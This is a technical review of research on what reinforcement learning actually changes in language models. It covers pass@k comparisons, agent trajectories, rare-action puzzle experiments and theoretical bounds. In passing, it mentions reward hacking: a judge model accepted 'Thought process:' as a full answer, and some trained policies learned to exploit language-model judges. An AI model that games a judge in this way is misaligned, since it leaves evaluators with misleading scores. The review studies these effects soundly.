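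Wang and colleagues then traced the cue to the training data. "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples used in Olmo's mid-training, a late stage of pretraining. The researchers repeated part of that stage with "okay" changed to "chicken" throughout. When they made the new model begin with "Chicken", it solved 37% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 2% for a model trained on the unedited data.

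The edited model almost never opened with "Okay". The word's probability after the full stop and line breaks had fallen from 0.15 to about 5 × 10⁻⁷, so 100,000 samples would be expected to contain at most 0.05 of these openings. But when Wang and colleagues supplied the word, the model still reasoned as well as before, which nobody would have noticed by counting outputs. RL on this model would be more likely to reinforce "Chicken", which led to about the same accuracy and was much easier to sample.

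It is unclear why Zhang and colleagues recovered only about a third of the gain with one word. They used a smaller model than Wang and colleagues, a lower limit on answer length (8,192 tokens instead of 31,744), and a different RL run. An opening word can help only a model that has already learned what usually follows it.

### Facts that 128 samples missed

Factual questions avoid most of the difficulty about methods, because the answer is only a few words long. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three instruction-tuned models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, to answer factual questions without writing any reasoning. They removed test questions about facts that appeared in the training questions. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, GRPO raised accuracy from 30% to 46% for Llama, from 23% to 37% for OLMo and from 21% to 34% for Qwen.

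They also drew 128 answers to each test question from the models before RL. When the original model's most likely answer was wrong and none of its 128 samples was right, the trained model's most likely answer was correct 6% to 13% of the time. The rate rose to about 52% when 9 to 16 of the samples had been right. The models were not trained on these questions during RL, so RL cannot have found and reinforced the answers directly and must have changed something more general about how the models retrieve facts.

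Some of the missed answers were not very rare. An answer with a probability of 1% has a 28% chance of not appearing in 128 samples. With 256 samples, the models before RL had closed most of the gap, which suggests that RL mainly turned known facts from less likely answers into the most likely ones.

The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, is another possible source of error, because in other work it accepted "Thought process:" as a complete answer. Yang and colleagues compared its verdicts with human ones on 200 answers from before and after RL and found that it had accepted no wrong answers, which makes widespread cheating unlikely.

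Questions that the models never answered correctly in 128 samples were the most useful for training. They made up about 18% of the training data, but training on them alone recovered about 83% of the full gain. Training on the same number of questions with 3 to 64 correct samples recovered 70%, and training on easier questions recovered 31%. Rewards on the hardest set started close to zero and rose steadily, because repeated sampling occasionally produced a correct answer and GRPO gives a large weight to a single correct answer in a group.

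RL brought no meaningful improvement on SimpleQA, where the models started at 4% to 5%. Gains also nearly vanished on Natural Questions when the reward required an exact match with the reference wording, which made successes rarer.

### Which claims conflict

Much of the dispute can be resolved by stating k, the number of attempts allowed per problem. An RL-trained model can be far more likely to solve a problem in one attempt, even when its base model solves more problems given 1,000 attempts at each. The single-attempt result matters more to a company choosing a model that will answer users once, and the 1,000-attempt result matters more to someone studying what a base model can do at all.

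The strongest versions of the two positions conflict, and neither fits the evidence well. Yue and colleagues claim that all of a trained model's reasoning is already in the base model's distribution. If this means only that the base model gives the reasoning a non-zero probability, it is true of any text. If it means that the base model would produce the reasoning in a realistic number of attempts, the puzzles where ProRL kept its lead are counterexamples. ProRL's claim to expand what models can solve holds for those puzzles, but on the wider set of questions its models lost more than three times as many as they gained.

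Most of these results fit the claim that RL improves sampling. The claim that RL sharpens the base model is different, and Zhang and colleagues' experiments count against it, at least for hard problems and the sampler they used.

RL may still find new solutions even though it changes few tokens, because one changed word can redirect everything after it. In Olmo's case, the changed words were common and led to reasoning that the model had learned earlier. The 5% of unlikely choices in *Sparse but Critical* might instead lead to reasoning that the base model seldom produces. The paper suggests that these rare choices may matter, since the better-performing model made more of them, but it does not test them separately.

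A question can also count as gained in Wu and colleagues' table if the trained model solves it once in 8,192 attempts, so the trained model may still rarely solve the nine mathematics questions that ProRL gained. Clearer evidence of a large change would be problems that the base model never solves in thousands of samples but the trained model solves often. All the mathematics results here come from models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, so they provide little evidence about much larger models or longer training runs.

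## Long agent trajectories built from ordinary steps

A language model working as an agent takes an action, reads the result and acts again, sometimes dozens of times before it receives a score. The record of one run is called a trajectory. RL may change the probability of each action only slightly, but these changes multiply over the run, so the starting model might almost never produce the whole trajectory. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured the probability of single actions and whole trajectories. They also found that RL-trained agents stayed ahead of their starting models as both got more attempts, unlike many of the models trained on mathematics.

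### Tasks and training

Zhu and colleagues used five environments. In FrozenLake, the agent crosses a grid to reach a goal. In DeepCoder-MT, it submits a program, sees the test results and revises the program. It queries databases in InterCode-SQL, calls software tools in BFCL, and works on command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench. The prompt always stated how many turns remained.

The main runs used GRPO with 16 trajectories per task and rewarded only the final outcome. The KL penalty was very weak (coefficient 0.001). The starting models were Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which the paper calls base models. Alibaba uses these names for post-trained versions, so the comparisons don't show what a purely pretrained model would do.

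### More samples and fewer turns

Zhu and colleagues sampled up to 128 trajectories per task, and the RL-trained agents solved more tasks than the starting models throughout that range. The result also held for two other RL algorithms, for two models outside the Qwen3 family, and on Terminal-Bench. The starting models might still solve some of the tasks they missed if given more than 128 attempts.

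They then fixed the number of attempts at eight and varied the turn limit, a measure they call Pass@T. These are the results for Qwen3-8B and GRPO:

| Task (full turn limit) | Starting model, quarter of the turns | RL, quarter of the turns | Starting model, all turns | RL, all turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake (70) | 34.0% | 31.9% | 58.5% | 78.0% |
| DeepCoder-MT (10) | 42.8% | 31.5% | 56.8% | 66.5% |
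| BFCL (24) | 4.8% | 3.8% | 37.8% | 45.0% |
| InterCode-SQL (10) | 29.8% | 27.0% | 40.8% | 49.4% |

With a quarter of the turns, RL made the agents worse on every task. The smaller model also did worse on three tasks and tied on the fourth. Some FrozenLake maps can't be finished that quickly, but an agent can in principle solve any of the programming and database tasks in one turn, so impossible tasks don't explain the pattern.

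The agents' weakness under tight turn limits seems to come from always training them with the full limit. When Zhu and colleagues instead chose a random limit for each group of trajectories, the agents scored 7.5 percentage points higher on average when allowed a quarter of the turns, and about as well or better when allowed all of them.

### Better recovery, not better single actions

To compare single actions, Zhu and colleagues took intermediate states from both models' trajectories and sampled 16 next actions from each model at every state. FrozenLake is simple enough that they could score each move by its exact value, assuming perfect play afterwards. For DeepCoder-MT, they scored each program by the share of tests it passed. The RL-trained Qwen3-4B did better at only 42.8% of the FrozenLake states and 46.8% of the programming states.

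The result reversed after mistakes, which Zhu and colleagues created by making a random bad move in FrozenLake or having a smaller model damage the program. From these error states, the RL-trained model chose the better action in 65.7% of FrozenLake cases and 67.3% of programming cases. It also finished more tasks than the starting model, 51.3% against 38.6% in FrozenLake and 38.5% against 22.9% in programming. Artificial errors may differ from an agent's own, but on BFCL the researchers used errors the models had actually made. Given 191 trajectories with a failed tool call, the RL-trained model corrected the error in its next action 41.4% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the starting model.

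The trained model's actions were also no better than the starting model's early in a trajectory, but became better later. During training on DeepCoder-MT, the reward for whole trajectories rose by 0.331 while the average score of single actions fell by 0.097. The single-action score in this programming task may undervalue some good actions, because submitting a rough draft to see which tests fail can be sensible when there are turns to spare. The FrozenLake result is harder to explain that way, since the agent can see where each move leads.

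Modest improvements in recovering from errors can greatly increase an agent's success rate on a long task. If an agent has a 30% chance of making an error it can't recover from on each of 20 turns, it succeeds with probability 0.7²⁰, or 0.08%. If it learns to recover from half of these errors, its chance rises to 0.85²⁰, or 3.9%, about 49 times higher. With 128 attempts, the chance of at least one success rises from 10% to 99%. A trained agent could therefore lead its base model in pass@k even if it acts no better when nothing has gone wrong.

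### How 20 turns add up to 228 nats

The probability of a trajectory includes the environment's responses as well as the model's actions. But both policies face the same environment, which responds to a given action with the same probabilities whichever policy took it. In the ratio of the two trajectory probabilities, those factors cancel, as *InterQ-RL* (2026) sets out, and only the text written by the model remains. The log-likelihood ratio is therefore

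Σ [log π_RL(rₜ | hₜ) − log π₀(rₜ | hₜ)]

where the sum runs over turns, rₜ is the model's full response at turn t, including its reasoning, hₜ is everything before it, and π₀ is the starting model.

On Terminal-Bench, this ratio reached about 228 nats for successful RL trajectories and 26 for successful trajectories from the starting model. If a trajectory has 20 turns, 228 nats is 11.4 per turn:

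20 × 11.4 = 228, and e²²⁸ ≈ 10⁹⁹

The RL policy is thus about 10⁹⁹ times more likely than the starting model to write such a trajectory word for word. The figure of 20 turns is only illustrative. *Tmax* (2026), which supplied the training tasks, reports 25 to 30 steps per task for a different model, and reaching the same ratio over 27 turns would take 8.4 nats per turn. In either case, the change per token can be small. If each response has 200 tokens, 11.4 nats per turn is 0.057 nats per token, so the typical token is only about 6% more likely under the RL policy.

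Zhu and colleagues also measured how improbable each action was under the starting model, excluding the reasoning. The mean negative log-likelihood was 12.20 for the RL agent's actions and 10.25 for the starting model's own. They describe these as per-token figures, but their formula sums over all the tokens in an action. The formula must be right, because picking tokens uniformly at random from Qwen3's vocabulary of about 150,000 would give 11.9 nats per token, and a working language model would not do worse than that on ordinary commands.

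The gap of 1.95 nats means that a typical RL action is about one-seventh as probable under the starting model as one of that model's own actions. That is unremarkable for one action, but 20 such gaps add up to 39 nats, a factor of about 10¹⁷. Compounding doesn't account for all the rest of the difference between 39 and 228, because the ratio also counts the reasoning, which the action figures omit, and depends on how probable the text is under the RL policy.

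Length alone does not explain the result either. Zhu and colleagues paired the two models' trajectories on the same task when their token counts differed by at most 10%. The paired trajectories' ratios still differed by 185.9 nats on Terminal-Bench and 805.8 on BFCL.

### A more certain policy also gains a large ratio

A narrower style alone can raise the log-ratio, and for an agent the increase adds up over turns. If the base model is equally likely to use any of 100 equally good wordings for each command, and the policy settles on one of them, the log-ratio grows by 4.6 nats per turn and reaches 92 nats after 20 turns, although the agent is no more likely to succeed. Growth of 11.4 nats per turn would require about 90,000 equally good responses, and five places in the reasoning with ten possible phrasings each would be enough.

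Certainty alone could produce a ratio nearly as large as the measured one, even if every action were typical of the starting model. Based on the action figures, a policy that picked one such action at each turn and always wrote it would gain about 10.25 nats per turn, or 205 nats over 20 turns.

The 26 nats for the starting model's own successes are also a sign of increased certainty. For trajectories sampled from π₀ on one task, the average of π_RL/π₀ over the successful ones equals the RL policy's success rate divided by the starting model's. An average of logarithms can't exceed the logarithm of the average, so

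average log-likelihood ratio ≤ log(RL success rate / starting success rate)

If the starting model solves a task once in 100 attempts, the right-hand side is at most log 100, or 4.6 nats. An average of 26 nats would require a success rate below one in 10¹¹, and at that rate nobody would have had any successful trajectories to score.

The sampling settings are probably the explanation. In their evaluations, Zhu and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 and discarded the least likely tokens, which both favour text that is already probable. If they scored this text with the models' unadjusted probabilities, the inequality no longer applies. In that case, a policy whose probabilities had become more concentrated would give even the starting model's trajectories a higher probability than the starting model does. The same effect would inflate the 228.

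Other research on agents gives mixed evidence about certainty. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trained research agents, notes that a modest drop in the variety of single actions can become a much larger drop over a whole trajectory. Its policies could keep making long searches that all followed nearly the same strategy. But *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) tracked two small models on three agent tasks and found that the log-probability of valid trajectories tended to fall later in training, so certainty can't be assumed to rise in every run. Measuring how varied both policies' responses are at the same states would show how much certainty contributed to the 228 nats.

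Even without this problem, the ratio would not give the starting model's chance of success, because that model can also succeed through trajectories the RL policy never produces. Pass@k measures that chance, within its sampling limit, and in the results with all turns, success was often far from rare. With eight attempts, the starting Qwen3-8B solved more than half of the FrozenLake and programming tasks.

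### Other work on samples and turns

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, introduced the measure that Zhu and colleagues adopted. Pass@(k,T) is the chance that at least one of k trajectories succeeds when each has at most T turns. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO to answer questions using a search tool, then drew 64 trajectories per question at each of several turn limits. The results with the largest limit were:

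| Type of question (100 each) | Starting model solved | RL solved | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no tool | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two separate searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On the dependent searches, such as finding a film's director and then that person's nationality, the starting model scored 36.3% with one attempt and the RL model scored 33.5%. The RL model overtook it at about four attempts and was 4 points ahead at 64 attempts. This reverses the usual pattern in mathematics, where the RL model leads with one attempt and the starting model overtakes it with more.

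The numbers are small, and if gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 5 to 1 would occur 22% of the time. Combining both kinds of search gives a split of 10 to 2, though, and one at least that uneven would occur only about 4% of the time. Zhai and colleagues conclude that the starting model could not answer the gained questions in any number of attempts, but 64 failures can't establish that, since they are compatible with a success rate of more than 4%.

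Zhai and colleagues agree with Zhu and colleagues that an agent's lead can grow with more samples, but not that the gain needs many turns. Both of their models improved little after two turns, and the RL model levelled off at a higher level. The difference probably comes from the tasks, because two searches are enough for these questions and leave few errors to recover from. The text of successful RL trajectories was also ordinary under the starting model, averaging 0.73 nats per token in the search queries and 1.12 in the reasoning. They describe the mechanism as reweighting strategies the starting model already had.

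Two other projects found that RL shortened trajectories. *KARL* (2026) trained search agents from GLM 4.5 Air, and the trained model's best score in two attempts exceeded the starting model's best in 16. On questions that the starting model always answered correctly, the average trajectory fell from 51.1 steps to 36.3. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), the median trajectory on one set of programming tasks fell from 150 steps to 98. The starting model's median failed run on those tasks passed 86% of the tests for the requested change, so a few better decisions could turn many failures into successes. Neither result fits the idea that RL helps agents mainly by teaching them to use more turns. Both are compatible with RL teaching agents to recover from mistakes, since an agent that recovers quickly could finish sooner.

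The RL model's lead can nearly disappear when both models get more attempts. *SWE-Master* (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on programming trajectories and then trained it with RL. RL raised the share of problems solved in one attempt from 57.8% to 61.4%. With eight attempts per problem, the two versions reached 70.2% and 70.8%.

In *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, Men, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on invented crafting tasks and drew a different conclusion about the starting model from the same kind of result. They argue that a pass@k near zero does not show that a model lacks an ability, because the model may know the solution but rarely sample it. All four also worked on the later study by Zhu and colleagues, in which they say that RL extends what the starting model can do within the sampled attempts.

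This holds for any finite number of samples, but rarity still matters for training. One of their models, which had learned from a mixture with twice as many poor planning patterns as good ones, solved none of the long tasks in 3,840 attempts. It still solved none after GRPO on long tasks.

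## Experiments that set how rare a behaviour was before training

In most of the earlier cases, nobody knows exactly how often the starting policy produced the behaviour that RL later made common. Some researchers have therefore set the rate themselves, by writing pretraining data in which the right action ranges from fairly common to almost absent, then running the same RL each time. RL fails to learn the action when it is rare enough, but the threshold depends on the length of training, the kind of reward and how much the training tasks have in common.

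### Why a group of failures changes nothing

GRPO gives each of the N attempts in a group an advantage, A, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward. It then moves the model's parameters in the direction

A₁ ∇log π(y₁) + A₂ ∇log π(y₂) + … + A_N ∇log π(y_N)

where ∇log π(y) is the direction that increases the log-probability of attempt y fastest.

With rewards of 1 or 0, if one attempt in a group of eight succeeds, the mean reward is 1/8. The success has an advantage of 7/8 and each failure has −1/8, so the update makes the success more likely and the failures slightly less likely. If all eight fail, every advantage is 0 and so is the sum, which means an attempt that went wrong only on its last line has the same effect as gibberish. The sum is also 0 if all eight succeed.

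Many versions of GRPO divide the advantages by the group's standard deviation. When all attempts fail, both are 0. Implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so the advantages stay 0. If the run has a KL penalty, only the penalty acts on such a group, pulling the policy back towards the reference model.

If a policy succeeds once in a million attempts and trains on groups of eight, about one group in 125,000 contains a success to reinforce.

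### A puzzle in which the right move is rare

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on simple puzzle games. In a typical game, a locked chest blocks the way out, and a key and a hammer lie next to it. The key normally opens the chest 80% of the time, but in 5% of games the rule has changed, so that the key never works and the hammer does. Every failure produces the same message, "nothing", which doesn't distinguish bad luck from a changed rule.

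After k failures with the key, the probability that the rule has changed is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2ᵏ)

which is 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. On the last try, the hammer is the better choice once this probability exceeds 44%. A player with enough moves should therefore try the key twice and then switch.

Each model learned from 9 million games played by two scripted players. One switched to the hammer with the probabilities above. The other switched only after four failures, which was too late to win under the move limits used in RL. By changing the mix of players, the researchers varied how often the hammer was chosen after two failures, from one in 23 decisions to one in 23,000, and the models learned to choose it about as often. The researchers calculated the models' probabilities directly, so they didn't have to wait for a rare action to appear in samples.

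They then ran GRPO without a KL penalty for 102,400 attempts per run and tested the models on nine rules, each with its own obstacle and usual tool. Of 210 runs, 138 learned the switch on none of the rules, 53 on all nine, and 19 on some. When the hammer had made up one in 23 decisions, 21 of 30 runs learned the switch on most of the rules. This fell to 10 of 30 runs when the hammer had made up about one in 115 decisions, and to none of 90 runs at one in 232 or rarer.

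In those 90 runs, RL cut the hammer's small starting probability by between a quarter and a half. The key still won most of the winnable games, so RL kept reinforcing it. Wu and colleagues saw rare successes disappear in mathematics too. They compared which olympiad problems the starting model and the trained model each solved within 256 samples. In one run, the starting model solved 22 problems that the trained model missed after 30 training steps, and 61 that it missed after 300 steps.

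RL doesn't always favour the familiar action. In models whose training data included early switching throughout, RL lowered the probability of choosing the hammer after one failure, when switching is premature, from 22% to 10%, and raised it after two failures from 56% to 77%.

### Counting successful groups

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could predict which runs would learn the switch from a number they calculated before RL began. It is the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switches and wins:

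D = Σ [1 − (1 − qᵢ)ᴺ]

The sum runs over every group in the run, and qᵢ is the base model's chance of switching and winning in one attempt at that group's problem. Each term has the same form as pass@k. The curve they fitted to 400 runs was

probability of learning = 1 − exp(−exp(−5.75 + 3.47 log₁₀ D))

This gives a 10% chance of learning at about 10 expected successful groups, 50% at about 35, and 90% at about 80. The chance is below 1% at two, so one or two successes would rarely be enough.

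If a policy succeeds in one attempt in 1,000 and trains on groups of eight, 0.8% of groups contain a success. Getting 35 successful groups therefore takes about 4,400 groups, or 35,000 attempts. The table applies the same calculation to other rates and to larger groups.

| Success rate per attempt | Attempts for 35 successful groups, groups of 8 | Attempts for 35 successful groups, groups of 64 |
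|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 830 | 2,300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 35,000 | 36,000 |
| 1 in a million | 35 million | 35 million |

If the success rate is one in a million, even a run as large as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, with about 5.3 million outputs, would be expected to contain only about five successes.

The count of successful groups also explains why the 90 failed runs did not mark an absolute limit. At the one-in-232 level, the researchers ran 20 more runs with groups of four, using four or eight times as many attempts, and 15 learned the switch, against a prediction of 15.1. Four times the original budget produced about 35 successful groups and gave roughly even odds of learning. The original budget would therefore have produced about nine, for which the curve gives about an 8% chance of learning. Nine successes in 102,400 attempts is about one in 11,000, much rarer than one in 232, mainly because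 only one game in 20 has a changed rule. By this count, a switch ten times rarer would need about 40 times the original budget, or 4 million attempts, for even odds.

Counting successful attempts instead of successful groups gave worse predictions. At the one-in-23 level, 9 of 10 runs learned the switch with groups of 4 or 16, 3 of 10 with groups of 64 and 1 of 10 with groups of 256, although every run had the same number of attempts. A run with groups of 256 covers only 400 problems, and about 20 of those have a changed rule, so it is very unlikely to reach 35 successful groups, however many attempts succeed.

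It is less clear why a second winner in a group adds so little. GRPO gives two winners in a group of 256 nearly twice the total weight of one. The optimiser, AdamW, rescales updates and may even out the difference, but the group count was still the best predictor when the researchers replaced AdamW with plain gradient descent.

The calculation assumes the success rate stays at its starting value, but practice can raise it. When each problem appeared eight times in a run, the chance of a winning switch on those problems had grown sixfold after 100 steps. With the same number of groups, 6 of 10 runs learned the switch when each problem appeared once, and all 10 did when each appeared 32 times. Restarting from the base model loses this progress, and dividing one budget among eight restarts reduced successes from 9 in 10 to 3 in 10.

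The threshold of 35 is specific to this puzzle and training recipe. A lower learning rate or plain gradient descent made the threshold two to three times higher, and a strong KL penalty raised it by about half. Model size made no detectable difference between 1.3 million and 85 million parameters, but those are all tiny models. The policies that learned to exploit language-model judges needed 234 to 804 rewards, which were counted differently and in a different setting. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues also tried their puzzle on OLMo-3-7B, a model pretrained on ordinary text, but it made too many invalid moves for them to run RL on it.

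### Rewards for getting part of the way

An all-or-nothing reward gives a near miss the same score as a complete failure, whereas a graded reward can lead a policy to a rare output in stages. Suppose a solution has five steps, and the policy gets each one right 10% of the time once the previous steps are in place. It completes the solution about once in 100,000 attempts, so getting 35 groups of eight attempts that each contain a success would take about 3.5 million attempts. If the reward also gives credit for each step, 57% of groups contain an attempt with a correct first step. Once the policy reliably gets that step right, the second step appears at the same rate, as does each later step in turn. At 35 successful groups per step, the five steps take about 2,500 attempts in total.

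Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, compared the two kinds of reward. In one task, the model had to produce a particular film quotation about a box of chocolates. They adjusted how often models wrote it before RL by fine-tuning some models towards the line and others away from it. These are the rates before and after RL with an all-or-nothing reward, from 10,000 samples each:

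| Model | Unmodified, before RL | Unmodified, after RL | Tuned towards the line, before RL | Tuned towards the line, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 42.8% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | 28.75% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.96% | 92.5% |

The models tuned away from the line stayed at zero. Clay and colleagues then gave the unmodified Qwen3-1.7B a graded reward based on edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that separate the output from the target. Its rate of producing the line rose from 0.48% to nearly 50%. They describe the all-or-nothing run on this model as a complete failure, but their table lists a final rate of 10.0%, about 21 times the starting rate. That run may have just been slow, since Qwen2-7B also made no progress for 40 steps before it learned the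 line.

In the second task, a single competition problem, the model had to count the pairs of integers between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. One way is to factor the equation into two lines, add the 67 points on one to the 51 on the other, and subtract the shared point (0, 0) to get 117. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was right in 3.9% of 128 samples. Training with all-or-nothing reward raised this to 10.2%. When a language-model judge also gave credit for five intermediate results, the model reached 92.2%, and some of its solutions differed from the one the researchers had used for fine-tuning.

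Clay and colleagues conclude that graded rewards can teach behaviours with vanishing probability under the base model, but the behaviours they succeeded in teaching started at 0.48% and 3.9%, which is uncommon but not vanishing. At 0.48%, about 144 samples from the untrained Qwen3-1.7B would give an even chance of seeing the quotation. The model they had tuned away from the answer to the competition problem comes closer to testing the claim. It never gave the right answer after RL with either reward, though its average score rose to about 0.6 with graded reward, so it had learned some of the intermediate steps.

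Graded rewards also require someone to know in advance which steps lead to the target behaviour, or at least to recognise progress towards it. They can reward the wrong outputs too. For models already tuned towards the quotation, a reward based on edit distance worked less well than the all-or-nothing reward, probably because a near miss received almost the same reward as the exact quotation.

### An action that RL never tried

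In one of the puzzle runs, the policy never tried the alternative tool on one of the nine rules during RL. Its probability of switching to that tool for that rule still rose by 93 percentage points. Because switching had earned no reward on that rule, the increase must have come from training on the other rules.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues think the policy learned a general habit of trying the other tool when the usual one fails. Their games make this easy, because every rule has the same structure and each alternative tool is the usual tool for some other obstacle. The all-or-nothing pattern across runs fits this explanation, since rules the models learned separately would probably not all succeed or fail together. The researchers have not examined the models' internals to check.

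The run is clear evidence that RL can make an action common without sampling it in that situation. It is weaker evidence about how rare such an action can be, because a rise of 93 percentage points shows only that the starting probability was at most 7%. The researchers also set the same level of rarity for all the rules. Making the switch common on eight rules and nearly absent on the ninth would show how well the habit transfers to that rule.

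### What the theorems assume

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, proved how much training RL needs, depending on the base model, in a simplified setting. Training changes only a final linear layer on top of fixed features. Each prompt has exactly one correct response, which is N tokens long, and each token has k possible values. There must also be weights for the final layer that score every correct token above its alternatives by a margin of at least γ.

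For prompts where the base model gives the correct response a probability of at least α, a version of policy gradient can reach a success rate of 1 − ε with a number of reward checks that grows roughly as

(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

If a base model does no better than guessing, its probability α of producing the correct response is k⁻ᴺ, where N is the response's length and k is the number of options at each position. The training needed therefore grows exponentially with length. In one test, N was 128 and k was 32, so the chance of a correct guess was less than one in 10¹⁹². The training needed to reduce the overall error rate to 1% depends on how probable the correct response is for the hardest 1% of prompts.

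They also proved a lower bound, which they call the base model barrier. For any method that learns only from final outcomes, there are tasks that require about this many checks. If a reward instead checks the response after every token, the worst-case number of checks grows with N × k rather than kᴺ, or 4,096 in the same test. This generalizes the advantage seen in the five-step example.

In that test, the prompts fell into 32 clusters, and in four of them the base model gave the correct response a probability below 10⁻¹². Training on about 4 million responses with outcome rewards left that probability near zero in all four, while token-by-token rewards raised the average across the four. Unlike the puzzle's rules, which share a single pattern, the clusters lie in nearly perpendicular directions, so most of the weights that matter for one have little effect on another. This is probably why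 reinforcing correct responses in other clusters did not help with these four.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also compared Qwen3-8B with its pretrained version on 500 mathematics problems and found that both failed completely on the hardest ones. This is weak evidence for a barrier, because they drew only 64 samples per problem.

Other theorems concern which outputs RL can make common. The simplest is that an output with zero probability under the reference model still has zero probability after KL-penalised RL. This rules out almost nothing in practice, because language models give nearly any text a non-zero probability.

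A stronger theorem comes from the 2025 version of the paper by Wu and colleagues, which described RLVR as a support-constrained form of optimisation, and *SAGE* (Lee, Kang and Hwang, 2026) restates it. The theorem assumes a probability threshold so low that the run's samples don't include outputs below it. Under standard training, any correct output whose probability is above the threshold after RL was then already above it before RL. The intuition is that RL cannot reinforce outputs it never samples.

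This result does not follow from the formula for the optimum of penalised RL, which multiplies the probability of every correct output by the same factor of at least 1. Under that formula, a correct output just below the threshold would cross it. The current version of Wu and colleagues' paper includes this calculation and concludes that reweighting can bring rare solutions within practical reach. The 2025 theorem therefore depends on what a finite run samples. It also assumes that reinforcing the sampled outputs does not raise the probability of others.

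The puzzle run violates that second assumption. The theorem is about whole outputs, and the 93-point gain is for a single action. But whole winning attempts must also have become much more likely, because an attempt is only a few moves long and the models already made the other moves reliably. A more serious limitation is that the action may have started at a few per cent, well above the thresholds the theorem is meant for. The run refutes the argument that an unsampled action cannot gain probability, but it does not show a one-in-a-billion output becoming common.

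Wu and colleagues' measurements also show that training can raise the probability of text it never sampled. They measured the perplexity of Claude Sonnet 4's solutions to olympiad problems that the ProRL model solved and its starting model did not. It was 1.65 under the starting model and 1.38 under ProRL, a gain of 0.18 nats per token in log-probability, although ProRL's training would never have sampled those exact texts. There were only a few such problems, and a long solution would still be far too improbable to appear word for word. On AIME 2024 problems that neither model solved, the perplexity of Claude's solutions instead rose from 8.76 under the starting model to 14.91 under ProRL.

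Lee and colleagues accept the 2025 theorem and propose a way around it. They multiply the reference model's probabilities by a guide function that favours underexplored outputs, so the KL penalty pulls the policy towards a different target. If ordinary RL would leave a correct output with a probability of 10⁻⁹, a guide that favours it 100,000 times more than the average output raises that to 10⁻⁴. This requires knowing which output to favour, so in practice their guides rely on signals such as the model's uncertainty about the next token. On a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, average pass@64 over three mathematics tests was 77.8% before RL, 77.1% after GRPO and 77.4% with a guide. These differences are too small to show that the guide let the model find new solutions.

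The base model barrier is compatible with the puzzle result because it implies only that some tasks are exponentially hard. The difficulty of a real task depends partly on whether what a model learns from common problems also works on rare ones. RL on factual questions improved answers to questions that were not in the training set, so some transfer happens in full-sized language models. But the starting models could already produce many of those answers within 256 samples, which makes those answers far more likely than the 10⁻¹² probability at which outcome rewards failed in the synthetic test.
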